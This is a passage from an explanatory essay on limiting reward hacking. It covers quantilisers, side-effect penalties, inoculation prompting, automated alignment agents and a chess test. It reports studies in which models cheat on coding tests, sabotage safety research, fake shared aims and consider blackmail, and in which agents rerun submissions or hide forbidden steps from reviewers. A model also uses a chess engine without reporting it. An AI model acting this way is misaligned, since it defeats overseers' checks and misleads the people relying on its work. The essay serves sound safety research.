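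Best-of-n sampling gives the same protection if developers draw the n actions from the trusted distribution. The agent can take a disastrous action only if one is among the n, and the probability of that is at most n times the probability of drawing one in a single sample. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples therefore has the same limit on risk as a quantiliser with q = 1/1000, and developers don't have to calculate the distribution.

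According to Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action's value. Without one, the trusted distribution might look acceptable only because a few very good actions with low proxy scores make up for many bad ones, and a quantiliser could discard the good actions and keep the bad. Imitating the trusted distribution is then the only approach with a guarantee.

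Carey also tested quantilisers that learned from human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the agent that maximised this proxy leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored indefinitely. The quantilisers did better than the maximiser in all three tasks. They did much better than plain imitation in the hopping task, with q at 1/100, but somewhat worse in the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. With only 380 recorded pinball games, the top hundredth was about four games, which is very little for a network to learn from.

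Repeated decisions weaken the bound. Suppose a disaster takes three independent steps in a row, each with a probability of one in 100 under the trusted distribution, so the disaster has a probability of one in a million. An agent that quantilises each step separately with q at 1/10 can raise this to one in a thousand, and with q at 1/100 it can make the disaster certain. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. The remedy is to apply the limit to the whole course of action instead of to each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to decisions over many steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

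A related agent chooses among states instead of actions. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), the agent visits every state, then settles in one picked at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 out of 1, 10 per cent of states reach it, and 1 per cent of all states give false readings. At most a tenth of the states the agent might pick then give false readings, so its true reward is at least 0.81 on average. A maximiser would choose the state with the highest reading, which could well be false.

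### Stopping early and discounting doubtful rewards

The simplest limit is to stop training before the agent has fully optimised the proxy. Developers rarely know the ideal stopping point, but the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted suggest that it is better to stop too early than too late. On their curve for reinforcement learning, stopping at a quarter of the ideal divergence from the initial policy keeps about 85 per cent of the possible gain, while continuing to four times the ideal keeps about 61 per cent. For best-of-n sampling, the figures are 75 per cent and zero.

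Early stopping relies on harm building up gradually. It does little against the sudden changes of strategy that Pan and colleagues observed, because an agent may discover a loophole before the developer stops training. It also limits good changes as well as bad ones.

A more selective approach is to train several reward models and lower an answer's score only when the models disagree about it. Suppose five models all give an ordinary answer 6 points, but give a strange answer 2, 4, 8, 12 and 14. The strange answer has a higher average, 8, but subtracting one standard deviation reduces its score to 2.9. The ordinary answer stays at 6, so the agent prefers it.

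Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement among an agent's value estimates with disagreement among the people who judge its behaviour. Singha claims that this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in grid worlds. However, the judges were simulated, and the method assumes that a reward is most likely to be wrong where disagreement is greatest. This assumption fails when everyone makes the same mistake, as the judges in the ball-grasping task may have done.

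The evidence from language models is more modest. In the chatbot setting, Liu and colleagues compared an ensemble of reward models with the other methods. The true reward was 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.12 with the ensemble, 16.32 with the max-min method and 16.51 with ORPO. An ensemble can also be combined with a penalty or quantiliser by supplying the proxy that either one uses.

### Penalties for side effects

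All of these limits compare the agent's behaviour or rewards with something familiar. A side-effect penalty instead compares the state of the world with a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It could protect things that designers forgot to list, such as a vase in a robot's path.

*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and others proposed in 2018, measures how easily the agent could still bring about each possible state. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state with that vase intact, whereas moving it incurs a small one. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and others developed, uses a set of other goals, which designers can choose at random. The penalty is the average amount by which an action, compared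 with doing nothing, changes how well the agent could pursue those goals. Gains count as well as losses, which gives the agent a reason not to acquire more power than its task requires.

A penalty on every difference from the baseline, which is how the world would have been without the agent, can defeat the purpose of the task. Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will fall off the end and break. The agent earns 5 points for taking it off the belt, then loses 1 point for each of the 20 remaining steps in which the world differs from the baseline.

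| What the agent does | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the vase off and leaves it safe | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| Takes the vase off, then puts it back after two steps | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The agent's best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then let the vase break. A penalty that counts only losses of reachability solves this problem, because the agent can reach more states with an intact vase than with a broken one. But this penalty no longer discourages the agent from gaining power, since power also lets it reach more states.

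Designers can instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Putting the vase back would then count as a new side effect, because the vase would otherwise stay safe. However, this comparison can miss delayed effects. Once an agent sets a car rolling towards a wall, the car will crash even if the agent then does nothing. The penalty therefore has to apply when the agent releases the car, which works only if the agent can forecast the crash.

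### What the limits depend on

Most of these methods need a reference that is already safe. A quantiliser protects against harmful actions mainly when they are rare under the trusted distribution. In Vaid's experiments, 7 per cent of agents cheated on a faulty programming task when given only the task. Only the agents that cheated passed the test, so they would all rank at the top. A quantiliser that used these agents as its reference would cheat 70 per cent of the time with q set to 10 per cent, and every time with q below 7 per cent.

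Using a neutral distribution doesn't avoid the problem. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses decision-makers including quantilisers that start from a uniform distribution. Sampling evenly from everything an agent could do is not a safe starting point if much of it is dangerous. Supporters of quantilisers can answer that the trusted distribution should come from careful people, whose worst actions are rare. This is reasonable for tasks that people already do well, but developers can only learn an approximation of those people's behaviour, which may be least accurate for rare actions.

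A change in conditions can also undermine the bound, because the bound limits how often the agent takes each action, while the harm an action does depends on the circumstances. If a change makes one action in 5,000 disastrous instead of one in a million, a quantiliser with q at 1/1000 may cause a disaster up to 20 per cent of the time. In 2006, buying top-rated mortgage tranches was ordinary conduct for a bank, so a trading agent that stayed close to what its human colleagues did could have bought them too.

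One reply is that the trusted distribution should change with the conditions. If it describes what a careful person would do in the present situation, the bound applies to that situation. But there may be no record of how people act in conditions that have never occurred. In that case, the agent could stop optimising and hand control to a person, provided it recognises the change and the person has time to act.

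Caution also limits what an agent can achieve, as the pandemic results show. An agent that stays within its reference can't discover a treatment or a design that the reference would never produce. Developers can try to proceed in stages, using each improved policy as the next reference, but the permitted increases in risk multiply. Two rounds with q at 1/10 permit a hundredfold increase in the probability of a disaster, the same as one round at 1/100, so stages help only if people find and remove dangerous behaviour between them.

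Developers will be tempted to loosen the limit, because the benefit is visible at once and the harm may not be. In the example with normally distributed scores, lowering q from 1/100 to 1/1000 raises the average score from 2.7 to 3.4. Even if the probability of disaster rises to its maximum of one in a thousand, a test of 500 runs has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no disaster. A developer that refuses this risk may lose customers to competitors that accept it.

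Calculating q in advance from an estimate of the possible harm reduces this temptation, and a regulator could impose a limit on all developers at once. The rule would have to cover the reference policy as well as q. Otherwise a developer could train the reference policy hard on the same objective and then apply a strict limit only to the remaining optimisation. Banks did something similar when they met their capital ratios by holding assets whose risk weights were too low.

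## Changing the training tasks and the instructions

Limiting optimisation does not correct a faulty objective. Developers can also fix an agent's training tasks or change its instructions so that a high score corresponds more closely to achieving the intended goal.

### Repairing tasks and graders

Only cheating earns a reward on an impossible task, so developers could remove such tasks from training. But if they discard every task that a model has never solved honestly, they may also discard tasks that are very hard but possible. A model that can solve a task in 1 per cent of attempts has a 37 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row, and the developer would then throw out a task that could have taught it something. Removing impossible tasks also doesn't fix solvable tasks that have a loophole. If honest attempts succeed half the time and cheating always succeeds, training still favours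 cheating.

A stronger grader can close the loophole. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. A program could pass these tests by stopping before they ran or recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. Models that learned these tricks ended up cheating in nearly every attempt and also behaved worse in situations unrelated to code. Models trained on a version without the loopholes did neither.

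Developers can close only the loopholes they know about, though. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inoculation Prompting* that better grading can be very difficult or expensive, especially as models approach superhuman ability. Even a grader that no agent can fool may still fail to measure something that matters, such as whether other programmers can read the code.

Using several measures makes it harder to score well by exploiting the quirks of one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that training methods chosen for their results on a single benchmark did not generalise. They therefore used three to five benchmarks for each fault and combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method removes 90 per cent of the fault on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60 per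 cent, but the geometric mean is zero. A method therefore has to improve every measure to score well, though it can still damage anything the benchmarks don't cover.

Varying the training conditions repairs goal misgeneralisation, as the randomised coins in CoinRun showed, but only if the variation separates the intended goal from the wrong one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which contained poison. All the poisonous recipes used fish or seafood, and none of the harmless ones did. The model gave no harmful or immoral answers to a set of ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful or immoral when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. The harmless recipes added variety, but because they included no safe fish dishes, the model could learn to connect the sea with doing harm.

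### Permitting the exploit during training

Some loopholes will survive every repair, and what a model learns from exploiting them may affect its behavior elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in November 2025 by using reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with known loopholes, taken from the company's production training. The researchers had told the models about the loopholes, either in the instructions or through extra training documents. The models learned to cheat. According to Jose and Stastny, the models also cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims, although the coding tasks required none of this.

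Dubiński and colleagues report that ordinary safety training afterwards removed the misconduct from tests that resembled conversations. This result was misleading, because up to 70 per cent of the misconduct remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

*Inoculation prompting* worked better. Developers leave the loophole in place but state in the training instructions that using it is acceptable, and they remove this statement when training ends. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the wider misconduct in the Anthropic study by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic began using the technique to train its Claude models. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, add that the company used it in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

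MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the effect to the model's original training text, in which cheating and other bad conduct tend to go together. Rewarding a model for a forbidden cheat may therefore make it act more like a character who cheats and behaves badly in other ways. If the instructions permit the exploit, using it is no longer a sign of that character, so rewarding it is less likely to encourage other bad conduct.

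Another explanation is that the model has to change less when the exploit is requested. Suppose a model uses an exploit in 5 per cent of attempts by default and in 90 per cent when instructed to. Making the exploit certain requires raising its log-probability by 3.0 without the request, but by only 0.1 with it. Training with the request should therefore change the model's default behaviour little. Wichers and colleagues found some support for this when they trained models on flawed example answers, each paired with an instruction to produce the flaw. In four of five cases, the instructions that produced the flaw most strongly before training also tended to prevent it best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

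Jose and Stastny independently reproduced the main result. They told some of their models that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", and those models learned to cheat but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. They tested this with scenarios in which a model could, for example, blackmail someone to stop the company installing a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. They also mention that Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from the technique with other models.

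The permission can also keep the cheating itself from carrying over. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated in nearly every attempt while their training instruction pointed to the exploit, but almost never after that instruction was removed. The method is sensitive to wording, though. Wichers and colleagues tried to keep a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" helped, but was much less effective when they replaced "Behave" with "Respond".

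### When the permission comes back

A model trained in this way may have learned to misbehave only when it has permission, and other text can resemble that permission. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Models trained without this instruction claimed to be Hitler 31 per cent of the time when asked their name. Most models trained with it hardly ever did, but the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent when the instruction reappeared. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often made them claim it again.

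The effect was weaker in conditions closer to reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers and writes out its reasoning. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When it had trained on its own answers, 11.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful or immoral with the training instruction present, compared with 21.6 per cent when it had trained on another model's answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's figures, but they suggest that ordinary tests may miss some of the harmful behaviour that remains.

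Users may accidentally give an agent something like permission to cheat. A programmer who writes "just make the tests pass" probably wants working code, but the request is close to the instruction that allowed cheating in training.

Africa and Holmes try to prevent this by giving the permission in a word that no user can type. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary and teach the model its meaning with about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without. They then use the token as the training instruction and delete it before release. On data containing reward hacks, a Qwen model inoculated in English gave harmful or immoral answers 14.7 per cent of the time when a user typed the training instruction or something close to it. When the model was inoculated with the token instead, the rate was 1.6 per cent. The method failed for flattery and harassment.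 It also hides the behaviour without removing it, and attackers with access to a model's weights could find strings that brought much of it back in two of the three models tested.

### Letting agents repair other models

Developers could test many more repairs if AI agents did the work. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 test repairs for ten faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any result, and trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results.

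For all ten faults, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the fault in almost every case in longer simulated conversations where another AI system tried to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. The comparison shows that agents can produce useful candidate methods within hours, but not that they are better researchers.

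The agents were themselves working towards a score, and some of them cheated. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. If random variation has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten identical submissions will score 4.6 points too high on average. Other agents made their training data imitate the format of a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden step so that the reviewer would miss it. Only one cheat reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The monitor that looked for cheating used the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that this model tends not to recognise.

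In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 per cent on a safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But the agent had been optimising for this audit, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their repairs survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

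They chose faults that people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about work that is harder to judge, where automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then release a faulty model with more confidence than if they had found no solution.

### The chess test

Some apparent cheating may come from unclear instructions, and clearer ones would then be the simplest fix. Researchers have often used chess to test this. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, researchers told language models to win against a chess program, and models such as o1-preview often hacked the game without any encouragement. Critics replied that changing a game's files to win is often harmless and that nobody had forbidden it.

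In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) examined this objection with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. He repeated Dean Valentine's experiment, in which the model is told that the test measures "your ability to play chess" and that only a win scores. Astra could run Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. It used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one and never mentioned the engine in its final report. Hoang then changed the wording, without forbidding the engine or any other tool.

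| Wording | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "your own ability", with a paragraph defining it as one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning | 0 of 5 |
| "your own reasoning", with no definition | 1 of 10 |
| Each of three very short definitions that mention reasoning | 0 of 10 |
| The short definition "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Five games are enough to show that the definition made a difference. If it had no effect, all five games played without the engine would fall in the group with the definition only about once in 53,000 times. But five games are too few to show that the problem has gone, because a model that used the engine in 45 per cent of games would still play five in a row without it one time in 20. A model that used the engine in 26 per cent of games would play ten in a row without it equally often.

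Hoang found the shorter wordings by trying 41 versions three times each and keeping the five most promising. This method favours lucky wordings, since one that leads to engine use 30 per cent of the time will still pass all three trials about a third of the time. He therefore tested the five again in fresh games, and the table gives only those results.

The first result is partly ambiguous. Developers train Astra to use tools, so "your ability" could reasonably include the tools within its reach. But a test of someone's chess usually means that they choose their own moves, and Hoang accepts that the original experiment still has some force for this reason. Astra didn't mention the engine, which looks suspicious, but the instructions Hoang published don't ask it to explain how it played. The strongest evidence for ambiguity is that, after the change, Astra lost all five games in which it had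 the longer definition, scoring zero, even though the engine that would have won them was still available. A model determined to win by any means would probably have used it.

The definition may instead have worked as a warning, because a linked file about what counts as one's own ability suggests that somebody cares about the point and may check. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" gave a weaker hint and still reduced engine use to one game in ten, but the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

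Agents sometimes break clearly worded rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had an explicit rule about which weakness to use, and many of Vaid's agents broke a plain ban on bypassing tests. Precise wording therefore helps when an agent has misunderstood the task, but much less when it understands the rule and expects to gain by breaking it. Brendan Long, commenting on Hoang's article, points out that Hoang could keep rewording the task until the behaviour stopped, but somebody using an agent for real work has to know beforehand that the agent will understand the wording.

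### Rules, standards and written principles

Hoang's successful wordings described what the test was meant to measure, rather than listing what was forbidden, and left Astra to work out that an engine did not fit. Lawyers draw a similar distinction between a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, and a *standard*, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. A speed limit is easy to check, but it permits driving at 50 on an icy road. The standard covers icy roads, but somebody has to decide what was reasonable.

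Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, proposes stating AI agents' goals as legal standards. His main example is *fiduciary duty*, the obligation of people such as trustees and financial advisers to act loyally and carefully for those whose affairs they manage. Nobody can list every choice a good adviser should make, but courts have applied the duty to many cases. An instruction that invokes the duty therefore carries context from those cases that a formula or an ordinary sentence lacks.

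Nay tested whether language models understood the duty, using thousands of questions derived from American court opinions. OpenAI's newest model at the time answered 78 per cent correctly, its predecessor 73 per cent, and a model from 2020 27 per cent, which was worse than guessing. He expected understanding to keep improving as models became more capable in general. That seems likely, but an agent can recognise a breach of duty and commit it anyway, as happened at Hugging Face.

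Nay also suggests using such legal judgements as rewards in training, which would bring back the problem of checking. A court hears both sides of a few disputes after the event, but a training run needs a verdict on every attempt. Another model would have to supply most of those verdicts, and the agent could learn to produce whatever that model scores highly instead of meeting the standard. Loyalty to one person also doesn't protect anyone else. Nay imagines a financial agent that bets on certain shares falling and then causes a plane crash that lowers their price. Its client would profit, so the agent would also need standards that protect other people.

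Rules can also be less exact than they look. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. The programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets for the same driving data. Each program was precise, but the programmers had made different choices about details that the law left open.

Recent evidence on broad principles is mixed, and none of these experiments compares a rule with a standard on the same task. Astra's response to "own reasoning" is a small success for a broad description. Jose and Stastny had less success teaching a principle in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning. But when it later learned to cheat on the coding tasks,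 it behaved worse in other situations than models that had not been trained on the documents.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could not undo the existing connection between cheating and bad character, and may even have strengthened it. New connections were easier to create. When documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their results, the model reasoned about ethics that way once it had learned to cheat. They used a single model and far less text than a large developer could, and they note that Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, which may work better. The main lesson for testing is that a model that can explain and defend a principle will not necessarily generalise from it in later training.

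Rules and standards suit different parts of a task. A developer can use a rule to forbid an agent to edit test files, because doing so is nearly always wrong and a program can detect it. Deciding whether the agent's code is a reasonable answer to the user's request requires a standard, and the judge who applies it might be mistaken.

### Revising the objective after release

No repair made before release will cover everything, so developers also correct objectives after seeing what an agent does with them. In an example invented by Nay, a client asks an AI financial adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement. It adopts an extremely risky strategy, so the designers change the objective to maximising the probability that she'll have a comfortable minimum. The next version makes its client steadily richer for years, but when she retires, she discovers that she can't sell her investments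 without destroying most of their value.

The designers could correct the first fault because they noticed it. The second stayed hidden until clients retired, because every statement before then showed rising wealth. If a firm takes on 1,000 clients a year and each retires 20 years later, about 20,000 people will have followed the faulty strategy before the first of them finds out. New clients can benefit from a revised objective, but retiring clients have no time to rebuild their savings.

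Nay expects a firm to release such an agent cautiously, starting with simple investments that are easy to sell and allowing others later. This limits the damage from early mistakes, but the first stage could not have exposed the fault in his example, which concerns investments that are hard to sell.

Harm can also be hard to notice because corrective training hides it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it give immoral answers in general, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The bad answers nearly vanished on ordinary questions. When the instructions asked for answers formatted as a Python program, bad answers appeared 0.41 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as on ordinary questions. A tester would need about 730 answers in that format for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer, and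 would first have to guess that the format mattered.

Even when people notice a harm at once, a new objective changes only what the agent does next. A corrected agent can refile documents it misplaced, but it cannot make people forget private records it published. Revising the objective is therefore most useful where people can spot mistakes quickly and undo them. Elsewhere, developers can restrict what an agent may do without approval, delay its actions so someone can check them, or keep backups so that more of its mistakes can be undone.
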